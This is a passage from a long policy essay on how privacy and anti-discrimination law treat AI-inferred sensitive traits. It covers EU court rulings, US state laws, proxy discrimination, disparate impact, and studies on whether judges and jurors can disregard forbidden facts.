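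The text of Article 9 leaves open whether data "reveals" a trait that a reader has to infer. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in case C-184/20, which began when the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian body failed to file a declaration of private interests. An ethics commission published parts of such declarations online, and these could include the name of a spouse or partner. A reader who sees that a man's partner is called Jonas will infer the man's sexual orientation, even though it isn't stated. In August 2022 the Court ruled that Article 9 covers data from which someone can learn a person's orientation by "comparison or deduction."

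Later rulings went further. In 2023 the Court held that Meta could be processing sensitive data when it linked people's Facebook accounts to their visits to websites about, for example, politics or sexuality. It didn't matter whether the resulting information was correct or whether Meta wanted it. In October 2024 the Court ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even when no prescription is needed and the customer might be buying for somebody else. The same day, it ruled in a case brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned at a public event that he was gay. The Court said Meta could not treat that remark as permission to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising. This fits Rumbold and Wilson's argument, since Schrems had chosen to disclose one fact without giving up his privacy over everything related to it.

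A leaked draft of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology laws, would have limited much of Article 9 to data that reveals a trait directly. The Commission dropped this limit from the version it proposed on November 19, 2025, but added an exception for sensitive data that remains in AI systems or their training data despite efforts to keep it out.

The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so it would probably not stop Martin from asking his assistant about a dinner guest. It does apply when he is hiring for his company, but Priya would have to learn of the inference before she could complain.

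The EU's AI Act restricts inference more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, politics, religion, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data means measurements of the body or of physical behavior, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The ban would cover a company that used Wang and Kosinski's method to find gay men from their photos, but not one that reached the same conclusion from Facebook Likes or forum posts, because those are not biometric data. The Commission's guidelines apply the same distinction to the Act's related ban on emotion recognition at work and in schools. Typing rhythm counts as biometric, but the content of the typed text does not. The ban on biometric inference also does not cover inferences about health.

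One argument for singling out inferences from the body is that people who stop posting online still have to show their faces in public. But machines make more reliable inferences from what people have written than from their faces, so the ban covers one of the weaker methods, while the more reliable ones are left to Article 9.

### American state laws

US states have been less consistent. Jennifer Dickey, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts California with Colorado. California counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer, and its authorities say businesses must disclose them even when they come from public data. Colorado has a separate category of "sensitive data inferences," such as concluding from GPS signals that someone visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim. A company must delete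 such inferences within hours unless the person explicitly consents.

Solove cites a third law, Washington State's My Health My Data Act, as one that recognizes inferences. It protects health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. Under the state attorney general's guidance, for example, a retailer's pregnancy score is health data, but ordinary purchases are not if the retailer draws no such conclusion from them.

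In many other states, companies can infer information that the law would stop them from collecting or selling. Panelists quoted by StateScoop, a news site about state government technology, said that people's right to have data deleted and the legal definitions of sensitive data often don't cover inferences.

Even a good definition may not help someone who has never dealt with the company. In Dickey's example, Alice shares health data from a wearable device, and the data helps a model find a high cancer risk in her zip code. Her neighbor Bob might then face stricter insurance screening, although he never used the device and received no privacy notice. Colorado's rule requires a company to tell people about sensitive inferences, but the company can't tell someone it hasn't identified. The sister-in-law whose pregnancy came up in the phone study was in a similar position.

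Harm from an inference can also be hard to prove in court. *Your Digital Doppelgänger* (2026) points out that an American plaintiff has to show a concrete injury, while an inference may affect what happens to someone without any clear moment of harm. Priya would struggle to show that an inference kept her from getting the job, because her only evidence is a rejection.

Asking people to protect themselves from AI inference doesn't solve the problem. *From Defense to Advocacy* (2026) uses the Johari window, a psychological scheme that sorts facts about a person by who knows them. Consent rules help people guard facts that they know and others don't, but do little for the "Blind Self," the facts that an algorithm has inferred and the person doesn't know. If a model detects Priya's illness before her doctor does, she can't decide to keep it secret.

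### A right to reasonable inferences

In 2019, the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a less absolute rule, a "right to reasonable inferences." It would cover high-risk inferences, which invade privacy, damage someone's reputation, or are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, an organization would have to explain why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for its purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable. People could then challenge unreasonable inferences about them.

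This proposal would handle errors better than a list of forbidden traits. A company that guessed someone's politics from how the neighborhood votes would struggle to show that its method was reliable. An employer who inferred ADHD from a calendar entry about medication could show that the inference was reliable and still fail to show that it was relevant. People would also learn that somebody is drawing conclusions about them, which Priya never did.

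The weakness of this right is that people can disagree about which inferences are "reasonable." An insurer can argue that an applicant's probable illness is highly relevant to the price of a policy, and it may be right about the statistics. Whether it should be allowed to use them depends on what insurance is for, and people disagree about that, as they do about what shops are for. The right also wouldn't restrict Martin's private curiosity unless it applied to individuals as well as organizations.

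### Solove's dilemma

In October 2026, Solove argued that privacy laws face a problem whether or not they recognize inferences. If they don't, a company barred from asking customers about their health can work it out from their shopping. If they do, nearly all data becomes sensitive. He had described the second problem in a 2024 article, which is summarized on the website of his training company, TeachPrivacy. He concluded there that most organizations are already processing a vast amount of data illegally.

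| What the law protects | Lotion purchases | Pregnancy score | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only facts the customer has stated | No | No | Target can infer what it couldn't ask |
| Conclusions as well, once someone draws them | No | Yes | Target keeps everything it needs to draw the conclusion again |
| Any data that could reveal a pregnancy | Yes | Yes | Much of the weekly shopping becomes sensitive |

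The EU Court has moved toward the last row, since it doesn't ask whether a company intended to learn anything. A defender of its approach could propose protecting only data that reveals a trait with reasonable confidence. That category would be fairly small if skeptics such as Engelmann and Nissenbaum are right that much data reveals less than researchers claim. It would include an order for medicine but probably not a bottle of lotion. But the boundary would move whenever somebody found a new correlation. A shop that had kept the same records for years could start breaking the law because a new paper showed that buying cotton balls reveals a trait.

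Washington's approach, in the middle row, avoids this, because a shop's records become health data only when the shop uses them to infer something about someone's health. It also matches the philosophical case against machine inference, which concerns deliberate efforts to find out things about people. Investigators could enforce it against a company like Target, which had its scores on file, but would find it much harder to enforce against a manager who asks an AI assistant one question and deletes the conversation.

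Solove himself would abandon the categories. He calls sensitive data "a dead end" and would base legal protection on the harm and risk of using data. Then nobody would have to decide whether lotion purchases count as health data. But if the law applied only after a harmful use, a company could keep a list of everyone who probably has multiple sclerosis, and Priya would have to trust the company never to use it against her.

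## The case for regulating decisions instead of knowledge

A list of people who probably have multiple sclerosis would do Priya less harm if nobody could lawfully use it against her. Under a use rule, Martin could know about her illness and think whatever he liked, but he would still have to judge her on her work.

A shop can use a record of lotion purchases to restock its shelves without harming anyone, but an employer could use the same record to avoid hiring pregnant women. For this reason, Solove (2024) argues in *Data Is What Data Does* that the law should regulate data according to harm and risk. His proposal goes further than a rule that covers only use, because it also covers collecting and sharing data. For example, a regulator could object to a list of probable patients because someone might steal it.

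Rules about decisions are also harder to evade by inference. An insurer barred from asking about an illness can guess it from a customer's purchases, one of the "end-runs" that Solove describes in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*. A rule against charging more for the illness would still apply, however the insurer learned of it.

A use rule requires forbearance and penalizes people who don't show it. It doesn't require Martin to approve of anything, but it would have given him some reason to expect trouble for leaving Priya off the shortlist. However, some people want privacy because they fear what others will do with a fact, and some simply don't want others to have it. A use rule addresses only the fear, so it would offer little to a Target customer who hated the company's guess about her pregnancy but received only coupons as a result.

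### When knowing more means discriminating less

*Privacy versus Antidiscrimination* (Strahilevitz 2008) argues that secrecy can make discrimination worse. An employer who wants to avoid hiring people with criminal records but can't check applicants' records may turn away black men in general, because a larger share of them have been in prison. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by what is believed about their group. Black men who have never broken the law may then lose jobs because of other people's crimes.

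Strahilevitz's main evidence is a survey in which Holzer, Raphael and Stoll asked employers about their most recent hire for a job that required no college degree. Among employers who ran criminal background checks, 24 percent had hired a black applicant, compared with 14.8 percent of those who didn't. The difference was greater among employers who said they would not hire ex-offenders, as one would expect if employers who didn't check were using race as a substitute for a record. But employers who run checks may also differ from the rest in other ways. Strahilevitz also reports two studies that compared states with more and less accessible records and reached opposite conclusions. He thinks their data was too noisy to settle much.

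He concludes that the government should publish more information, including all criminal convictions of adults, and should pay employers to give ex-offenders a second chance. He makes an exception for traits that the law already protects. He calls publishing everyone's HIV status a bad idea because decisions based on HIV status may be nearly as bad as decisions based on race, even though publishing it might spare healthy gay men from suspicion.

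The argument depends on the published facts being accurate, and a court record is much more reliable than an inference. If a model flags an applicant as a probable ex-offender because he resembles other ex-offenders, the employer is still judging him as a member of a group, though the group is now harder to describe.

More knowledge also helps a prejudiced employer find excuses. As Strahilevitz points out, an employer who knows only an applicant's race will struggle to explain a rejection. One who knows a lot about the applicant can usually find a neutral reason, and an AI-written dossier probably contains such a reason for rejecting almost anybody.

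Hiding a trait works well when little else reveals it. Some orchestras hold auditions behind a screen, so the judges hear the playing but little that would reveal the musician's sex. Removing the name from a résumé helps less if the résumé still lists a women's college. Models that infer traits from ordinary data make hiding the obvious clue less effective, so protecting people has to depend more on rules about the decision itself.

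### Whether a wrong guess counts

Older anti-discrimination laws mostly concern people who have the trait in question. Inference produces many people who don't, and lawmakers have treated them inconsistently.

| Law | Decisions covered | Protection if the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US disability law | Jobs | Yes, if the employer thinks the person is ill now |
| US genetic law | Jobs and health insurance | Doubtful |
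| EU cancer-history rule | Insurance linked to consumer credit | Doubtful |
| US and EU law on sexual orientation | Jobs | Probably |
| UK Equality Act | Jobs, services and more | Yes, for most traits |
| US law on politics | Government jobs; private jobs in some places | Yes for government jobs; otherwise it varies |
| UK spent-conviction law | Jobs and insurance | No |
| Maryland pricing law | Groceries | Yes |

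### Health

The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whom an employer merely "regards as" having an impairment. Congress broadened this part of the Act in 2008, so Priya would only have to show that Martin rejected her because he believed she had an impairment. She would have the same claim if his assistant had been wrong and her hands were numb from typing. The Act excludes conditions that are both minor and expected to last six months or less, and it covers only employers with at least 15 workers. Someone protected solely because of an employer's belief also can't demand changes to the job.

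The Americans with Disabilities Act offers weak protection against decisions based on predicted illness. An employer in Tampa fired a massage therapist who refused to cancel a trip to Ghana, because it feared that she would catch Ebola there. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did not protect her, because the employer thought she might become ill, not that she already was. On that reasoning, an employer in the states under that court could reject a healthy applicant because a model predicts that she will develop multiple sclerosis in five years.

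The English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in the same year. Norfolk's police force had rejected a transfer request from an officer with slight hearing loss because a manager feared that she would end up unable to do front-line work. She was not disabled, but she won because the manager had treated her as someone whose condition would become a disability.

The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 forbids health insurers and employers with 15 or more workers to use genetic information against people. It doesn't cover life, disability or long-term-care insurance, so a life insurer can charge more because of a genetic test unless a state forbids it, as Florida has since 2020.

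The Act defines genetic information largely by its source, such as a test or a family's medical history. In 2015 two warehouse workers in Georgia won a case under it because their employer had compared their DNA with feces that somebody kept leaving in the building. The tests cleared both men and revealed nothing about their health, but they still counted as genetic tests under the Act. If a model infers from shopping data that a woman carries a cancer gene, it uses neither a test nor her family history, so the Act may not cover the inference even if it is correct.

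Europe has begun to limit how long insurers can use a true cancer diagnosis. Lenders often sell insurance that repays a loan if the borrower dies or becomes too ill to work, and cancer survivors have had to pay more for it or go without. Under Directive 2023/2225, which has applied since November 20, 2026, each EU country must choose a period of at most 15 years after the end of treatment. After that, insurers can't use data about the diagnosis for a policy linked to consumer credit. The directive doesn't cover mortgages, but French law does, and since 2022 its limit has been five years.

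The insurer may still know about the cancer, but it has to act as though it didn't. But the rule is designed for people who actually had cancer. If a model wrongly concludes that a man once had leukemia, he has no date on which treatment ended, so the waiting period never starts. He would have a better argument in data-protection law, because regulators treat a predicted illness as health data under the GDPR, as the IAPP article notes.

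### Sexuality and politics

When Strahilevitz wrote, American federal law did not protect gay people from discrimination at work. The Supreme Court changed that in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). It reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman who is attracted to men, has fired him partly because of his sex. The same reasoning applies if a model wrongly inferred that he was attracted to men, although the Court did not have to decide that.

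An EU directive of 2000 forbids discrimination at work based on sexual orientation. It doesn't mention mistaken beliefs about a person's orientation, but a case under the similar directive on race suggests how the EU's Court of Justice would treat them. In a mostly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, an electricity company had put its meters at least six meters above the ground, where customers couldn't read them. A shopkeeper who was not Roma complained. In 2015 the Court ruled that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because she suffered from the same measure as her neighbors.

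British law is clearer. The Equality Act 2010 forbids treating someone worse "because of" most protected traits, whether or not that person has the trait. Even before the Act, the Court of Appeal had sided with Stephen English, a salesman whose colleagues taunted him as gay after learning that he had gone to boarding school and lived in Brighton. He was married with children, and his colleagues knew he was straight.

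Politics gets much less protection. No American federal law bars a private employer from rejecting applicants because they are Republicans or Democrats. The District of Columbia forbids discrimination based on actual or perceived party affiliation, and California bars employers from trying to control their workers' politics, but many states have no such rule.

The Constitution can protect government workers from being punished for their politics, even when their employer is wrong about what those politics are. Jeffrey Heffernan, a police detective in Paterson, New Jersey, picked up a yard sign for his bedridden mother, who supported a candidate for mayor. Colleagues saw him with it, and his superiors demoted him the next day because they wrongly believed he was backing the candidate. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that he could sue, because his claim depended on their reason for demoting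 him. Presumably, an officer could also sue a city that demoted him because a model guessed his vote wrong.

### Past conduct

Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, a conviction becomes "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence. Since 2023, a conviction that led to a prison sentence of up to a year becomes spent one year after the sentence ends, provided there is no new conviction. The law then treats the person, for most purposes, as if they had never committed the offense. Insurers and most employers have to ignore the conviction, though hospitals hiring doctors and schools hiring teachers do not. Someone who publishes a spent conviction out of malice can lose a libel case even if the story is true.

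Parliament has in effect ordered people to disregard old information, which Mayer-Schönberger hoped they might learn to do for themselves. The order is weak where it matters most, because an applicant who is turned down for a job over a spent conviction has no straightforward way to sue.

New York lets employers consider a conviction no matter how old it is, but they can't reject an applicant over it unless it bears directly on the job or hiring the person would pose an unreasonable risk.

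Both laws apply only to convictions. A woman whom a model wrongly flags for theft has no conviction that could become spent, and neither does the volunteer whose infidelity an AI agent uncovered. Conduct that never reached a court can count against someone forever, so British law gives convicted thieves a protection that it doesn't give people who are only suspected of theft.

### Grocery prices

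Maryland's ban on personalized grocery prices, in force since October, stops large stores and food-delivery services from using a customer's personal data to charge her more. The ban applies whether or not the data is accurate or the trait is sensitive. If a large store charges Priya more for bread because its software infers from her data that she is too tired to shop around, the store breaks the law even if the inference is wrong.

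The exceptions are wide. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) lists loyalty programs, promotional offers and prices that customers get by agreeing to share data. So a store could apparently raise the shelf price of a loaf from $5 to $6 for everyone, then send a $1 coupon to each loyalty-program member it infers might otherwise shop elsewhere. Priya would pay $6 because of an inference about her, though the store never raised the price for her in particular. The definition of personal data also excludes publicly available information, which the agents that write dossiers rely on.

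A separate clause of the Maryland General Assembly's *Protection From Predatory Pricing Act* (2026) partly closes the gap by barring these stores from using "protected class data" to deny someone an advantage that others get. The term includes data that identifies a legally protected trait "directly or by implication." A store would seem to break this rule if it withheld the coupon because her purchases implied a disability, but not if it did so because she always shops in a hurry.

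Priya couldn't sue in either case. Only the state can enforce the law, and it must first give the store 45 days to fix the problem. If the store doesn't, the fine can reach $10,000, or $25,000 for a repeated violation. The attorney general's office asked for a lawyer and a technologist to investigate, at about $325,000 a year, but the legislature's analysts weren't sure there would be enough complaints to justify them.

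Other places are following. *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 on November 12 to ban surveillance pricing by retailers and other businesses, with fines of up to $1,000 per violation. Seattle passed a ban in October, and New Jersey and Connecticut also have bans. A statewide New York bill has been waiting for the governor's signature since the summer. The public evidence that companies set prices this way is limited. The City Council cited a whistleblower who said that a large ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low.

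### Rejecting people by proxy

An employer can obey a use rule and still exclude most of the people the rule protects. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs at a company, and 100 of them have an illness the company may not consider. A shopping pattern occurs in 80 of the 100 who are ill and in 90 of the 900 who aren't. If the company rejects everyone with the pattern, it turns away 80 percent of the ill applicants and 10 percent of the others, without considering the illness. The pattern is a proxy, a permitted piece of data that stands in for a forbidden one because the two are correlated.

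This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the company asks for software that predicts who will take long sick leave, and that half the ill applicants would take it, compared with a tenth of the rest. Among the 170 people with the pattern, 49 would take long leave, or 29 percent. Among the other 830, 91 would, or 11 percent. The pattern therefore looks useful, and the software will find it even if its data doesn't mention illness. But the company gains little by rejecting those 170 people, 121 of whom would not have taken long leave. The share of leave-takers falls from 14 percent of all applicants to 11 percent of those who remain.

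Hellman (2025) explains in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that if the law forbids using one pattern as a proxy for a trait, a machine-learning system will find another that correlates with the trait, perhaps slightly less well. The last row below shows a hypothetical second-best pattern that occurs in 60 of the ill applicants and 135 of the others.

| Basis for rejection | Ill applicants rejected, of 100 | Others rejected, of 900 | Share of those rejected who are ill |
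|---|---|---|---|
| The illness itself | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Best shopping pattern | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Next-best pattern | 60 | 135 | 31% |

Each ban helps some ill applicants and hurts a larger number of healthy ones. The healthy applicants may have no claim of their own, because the company never regarded them as ill and, as far as anyone there knows, rejected them for how they shop.

It is also hard to say which patterns ought to count as proxies, since nearly everything correlates with something. Hellman compares three answers.

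Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz propose a statistical test in which a pattern is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. By this test, the shopping pattern is a proxy for illness. Half of the ill applicants and a tenth of the others take long leave, whether or not they have the pattern, so anyone who knew who was ill would learn nothing more from the shopping. The test also covers an insurer that can't use genetic information but notices who belongs to a Facebook support group for a genetic disease. It doesn't cover a bank that lends by zip code, because zip codes also reflect income and wealth and would still help to predict repayment among people of the same race. Yet the bank would turn away a disproportionate number of black and Latino borrowers.

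Another answer is that a pattern is a proxy for a trait when past discrimination explains why the two go together. By this test, a zip code is a proxy for race if past discrimination explains where black families live. But the Facebook group no longer counts as a proxy, because people with a genetic disease would seek one another's company even in a society that had always treated them well.

Under American constitutional law, the test is intention. In 1979 the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favored veterans for state jobs, although almost 98 percent of veterans were men, because the state had not adopted it to exclude women. Hellman notes that machine-learning systems have no motives, so this test permits any proxy that software finds by itself.

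She doesn't think statistics can decide between the three. Calling something a proxy means saying that the law should treat it like the protected trait, and whether it should depends on what makes discrimination wrong and why that trait deserves protection. Rules about use therefore face much the same difficulty as rules about inference, where it was also hard to say which data is sensitive.

Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by listing what a decision-maker may use. Since 2014, American health insurers that sell to individuals and small businesses can vary a premium only by age, location, tobacco use and whether the plan covers a family. Such an insurer might infer that Priya has multiple sclerosis, but it cannot lawfully charge her more for it, even by proxy. This works because lawmakers decided that healthy customers should share the costs of sick ones. Hiring is less suited to a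 short list, because employers have good reasons to consider many things about an applicant.

### What Priya would have to prove

To sue Martin's company for deliberate discrimination, Priya would have to show that he rejected her because of her illness. The company would reply that another candidate was better, and she would have to show that this was a pretext. She would also need evidence that Martin knew of the illness or suspected it. A colleague who had told the whole office about a diagnosis could easily prove that he knew. Priya told nobody, and the only record of what he suspected may be a conversation he had with an AI assistant and has since deleted.

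European law eases the applicant's burden of proof a little. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. But in 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant has no right to find out whom the employer hired instead. An employer's refusal to reveal anything can still count against it.

American law has another route, called disparate impact. The applicant shows that a practice excludes a protected group much more often than others, and the employer then has to show that the job requires the practice. She doesn't have to prove what anyone believed or intended. In the shopping example, the company accepts 20 percent of the ill applicants and 90 percent of the rest, so the ill applicants' rate is less than a quarter of the others'. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted for race and sex in 1978, a rate below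 four-fifths of the highest group's raises suspicion.

When a company screens thousands of people with one piece of software, its decisions produce statistics like these. Martin's decision about a single job does not, so disparate impact is more useful against automated screening than against a manager's private decision.

Calculating the rates also requires somebody to know which applicants are ill. Northern Ireland forbids discrimination over a person's actual or supposed religion or politics, and it makes most employers report how many Protestants and Catholics they employ. If workers won't say which community they come from, an employer can infer it from information such as the schools they attended. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) similarly inferred borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses when it accused Ally, a car lender, of overcharging minorities. Ally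 agreed in 2013 to pay $98 million. A strict ban on inferring sensitive traits could have blocked both of these efforts to enforce rules on how such traits are used.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases as low a priority as possible. The agencies have since gone further. In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding its disparate-impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). The Education Department rescinded its own rule in July, and now treats a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission also decided not to enforce disparate impact, according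 to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026).

Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Commission argued such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. The second argument has some merit, because a company that fears a lawsuit over its acceptance rates can protect itself by accepting people from each group in the right proportions, which means considering the trait it is supposed to ignore. But the company can also stop using the shopping pattern, or show that the job requires what the pattern measures.

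Some of the changes are unfinished. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that a civil rights group is trying to overturn the CFPB's rollback of its protections against lending discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on hiring, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

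The agencies can't repeal statutes. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the disability act separately bans hiring criteria that screen out disabled people unless the job requires those criteria. Applicants can still sue under both, at their own expense and without an agency to gather the statistics. People who rely on the education and transportation rules have lost more, because the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private citizens can't bring disparate-impact cases under the law behind those rules. That left enforcement to the agencies, which have stopped.

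The administration still objects to some uses of proxies. Hellman cites a July 2025 memorandum in which Attorney General Pam Bondi warned universities and others with federal funding that it is unlawful to adopt neutral-sounding criteria in order to favor or disadvantage people by a protected trait. That rule would cover an employer who chose the shopping pattern to keep ill people out, but not one who asked for software to predict sick leave and never looked at how it made its predictions.

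## Whether people and machines can disregard what they know

Suppose Martin now tries to be fair to Priya by judging her application as if his AI assistant had never told him that she probably has multiple sclerosis. A use rule works on a well-meaning manager only if he can do this. Forbearance depends on the same ability whenever the person keeping quiet about a fact also has a decision to make. If Martin can't do it, Priya may not get the job because of her illness, even though he wishes her well, and the threat of a fine won't help.

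Courts are a good place to test this ability, because the law often requires judges and jurors to ignore something they have heard.

### Judges

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave short invented cases to 265 American judges at five training conferences. For each case, some judges read a version with a fact they had to ignore, and others read the same case without it. In one case, a student was accused of sexually assaulting another student at a fraternity party, and the defense wanted witnesses to testify that she often had casual sex when drunk. Arizona bars such testimony, and 35 of the 48 judges who read about it excluded it. Of those 35, 20 percent convicted, compared with 49 percent of the judges who hadn't read about the testimony.

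| What the judges had to ignore | Judges who hadn't seen it | Judges who had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| An accuser's sexual history | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |
| A plaintiff's admission to his lawyer that he had no case | 56% ruled for him | 29% ruled for him |
| A $10 million demand in settlement talks | Average award $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A $175,000 demand in settlement talks | Average award $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
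| A plaintiff's 14-year-old fraud conviction | Average award $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a drug offender told prosecutors after they promised not to use it | 78 months in prison | 86 months |
| A confession made after police had refused to call a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% convicted |
| The drugs and gun that a search had turned up | 24% found grounds for the search | 28% found grounds |

Where judges had to rule on whether they could use the fact, the right-hand column covers only those who ruled correctly that they couldn't. (In the last case, the ruling on the search was itself the result.)

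The settlement demands shifted the whole range of awards, not just a few extreme ones. The median award rose from $700,000 to $1 million after the high demand and fell from $600,000 to $500,000 after the low one. But the effect of the old conviction was only marginally significant. The last two rows also do not prove that judges can ignore a confession or the result of a search. The test of the search would probably have detected a difference of 30 percentage points, but it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a difference of 20.

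Judges who excluded the sexual history may also have differed from those who admitted it. But suppose that, among the judges who didn't see it, all those who would have admitted it (about 27 percent) convicted. The rest would still have convicted about 30 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent among judges who saw the evidence and excluded it.

Wistrich and his colleagues think the forbidden facts influenced judges without their realizing it. They acknowledge that the judges might instead have been able to ignore the facts but preferred what they saw as a just result. For example, a judge who has heard the plaintiff admit that he has no case may not want to reward him for suing. The difference matters for rules about how information may be used, because a penalty might persuade a manager to ignore someone's illness if he is able to, but it does little if he isn't.

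Both cases in which judges did well involved familiar rules about police conduct. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have a rule of thumb for searches, such as never accepting an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs, so they don't have to imagine what they would have thought without knowing the result. Judges who had read the confession may have compensated by demanding stronger proof from the other evidence. But more experienced judges did no better in either case, which is weak evidence against the idea that practice teaches people to ignore what they know.

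Several judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the contract case, although this wasn't one of the listed answers. Martin could likewise withdraw by handing Priya's application to a colleague who has heard nothing about her health. This would protect her better than trying his best to forget, as long as he didn't hint at why he was handing it over.

### Jurors

*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, a 2006 analysis by Nancy Steblay and colleagues, combined 48 studies with a total of 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably affected verdicts, even when jurors were told to ignore it. Jurors complied better when the judge explained why they should ignore the evidence. When lawyers argued over evidence and the judge allowed it, the dispute drew attention to the evidence and increased its influence.

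Whether people can disregard information seems to depend on the reason they are given. *Effective?* (2019), a post on a blog about juries, describes a 1997 study in which mock jurors disregarded evidence that they had reason to doubt, but not evidence that the judge had excluded on a technicality. If this holds outside the courtroom, people will find it easier to dismiss an inference as unreliable than to ignore one they believe. Priya would then be safer if Martin thought his assistant was often wrong. A use rule has to work even when he thinks the assistant is right, which will happen more often as models improve.

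How easily people can disregard a fact also depends on what the fact is. In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors ignored neutral evidence that the judge had ruled inadmissible, but unusual inadmissible evidence made them more inclined to convict. Many sensitive traits are unusual, and people hide them partly because others would find them striking. Martin would probably find it easier to forget that Priya has a cold than to forget something unusual about her.

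### Old misconduct

A fact's influence might fade with time even if people can't disregard it by trying. In four experiments, two of them with real incentives, Brandimarte, Vosgerau and Acquisti (*Differential discounting and present impact of past information*, 2018) told participants about something good or bad that a person had done and varied how long ago it had happened. Old acts of generosity counted for much less than recent ones, but greedy or immoral acts counted for almost as much however old they were.

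So a dossier gets less flattering with age even if nobody adds to it. If a man steals from an employer and rescues a neighbor in the same year, 20 years later he will still get nearly full blame for the theft but much less credit for the rescue.

Participants thought that bad acts revealed more about a person's character, so an old theft still seemed to be evidence of what the thief was like. The results were not simply due to participants remembering the bad acts better or finding them more extreme. Mayer-Schönberger's cognitive adjustment would therefore require people to change their beliefs about character as well as notice dates. Britain's law on spent convictions sets a date after which most employers have to ignore a theft, but an employer who knows about it may see no reason to think the thief became more honest on that date.

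### Employers who look applicants up

Researchers showed judges and jurors the forbidden fact, but an employer often has to look for it. In *An Experiment in Hiring Discrimination via Online Social Networks*, Acquisti and Fong (2016) applied for more than 4,000 American jobs in 2013 on behalf of four invented men with the same qualifications and photo. The men's résumés didn't mention religion or sexual orientation, but their Facebook profiles showed that one was Muslim, one Christian, one gay and one straight. The researchers assembled these profiles from details on real people's profiles.

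Each employer received one application and could learn about the trait only by searching for the applicant's name. Acquisti and Fong used Google and LinkedIn statistics to estimate that at least 10 percent of employers searched, and probably about 29 percent. They left out companies with 15 or fewer employees, so federal law prohibited the employers in the study from rejecting applicants because of their religion.

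| Applicant | Invited to interview, all employers | Ten most Republican states | Ten most Democratic states, including Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 12.6% | 17.3% | 11.6% |
| Muslim | 11.0% | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Straight | 10.6% | 15.4% | 11.2% |
| Gay | 10.7% | 14.3% | 11.7% |

The national gap between the Christian and the Muslim was too small to rule out chance. The gap in Republican states was statistically significant, but only 184 employers there received an application from any of the four men, and the Muslim's 2.3 percent invitation rate apparently represents a single invitation. Acquisti and Fong found the same pattern when they compared counties instead of states, so the gap probably wasn't due to chance, though its size is very uncertain.

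In those places, a use rule did not stop some employers from acting on what they found. The experiment can't show whether those employers tried to ignore the information. It also can't show that employers had no bias against gay applicants, because they may not have looked at the profiles, or may have looked only after an interview. Attitudes may also have changed since 2005, when a similar experiment found that applicants who signaled on their résumés that they were gay received fewer invitations.

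The small national gap could matter more as searching gets cheaper. If the gap is real, 29 percent of employers searched, and only they could discriminate, then a gap of 1.7 percentage points among all employers means a gap of about 6 points among those who searched. Many more employers will search when an AI agent can look up every applicant for a few dollars.

Applicants can hide their profiles, but Acquisti and Fong point out that an employer may suspect that an applicant with little online presence has something to hide. Hiding a profile also keeps the employer from seeing anything in it that would help the applicant.

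### Hiding criminal records

Many American states and cities have adopted "ban the box" laws, named after the box that applicants with a criminal record have to tick. These laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on application forms, though employers can usually still check later in the hiring process. Supporters hoped that employers would first get to know an applicant's strengths.

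The economist Amanda Agan and the law professor Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after laws barred employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. They randomly varied whether an applicant had a typically black or white name and whether he had a felony conviction. Employers that asked about records were 63 percent more likely to call back an applicant without one. But at companies that had to remove the question, the gap in callbacks between white applicants and equally qualified black applicants grew from 7 percent to 43 percent. Agan and Starr suggest that employers who could no longer see a record guessed from race, and overestimated how much more often black applicants had one.

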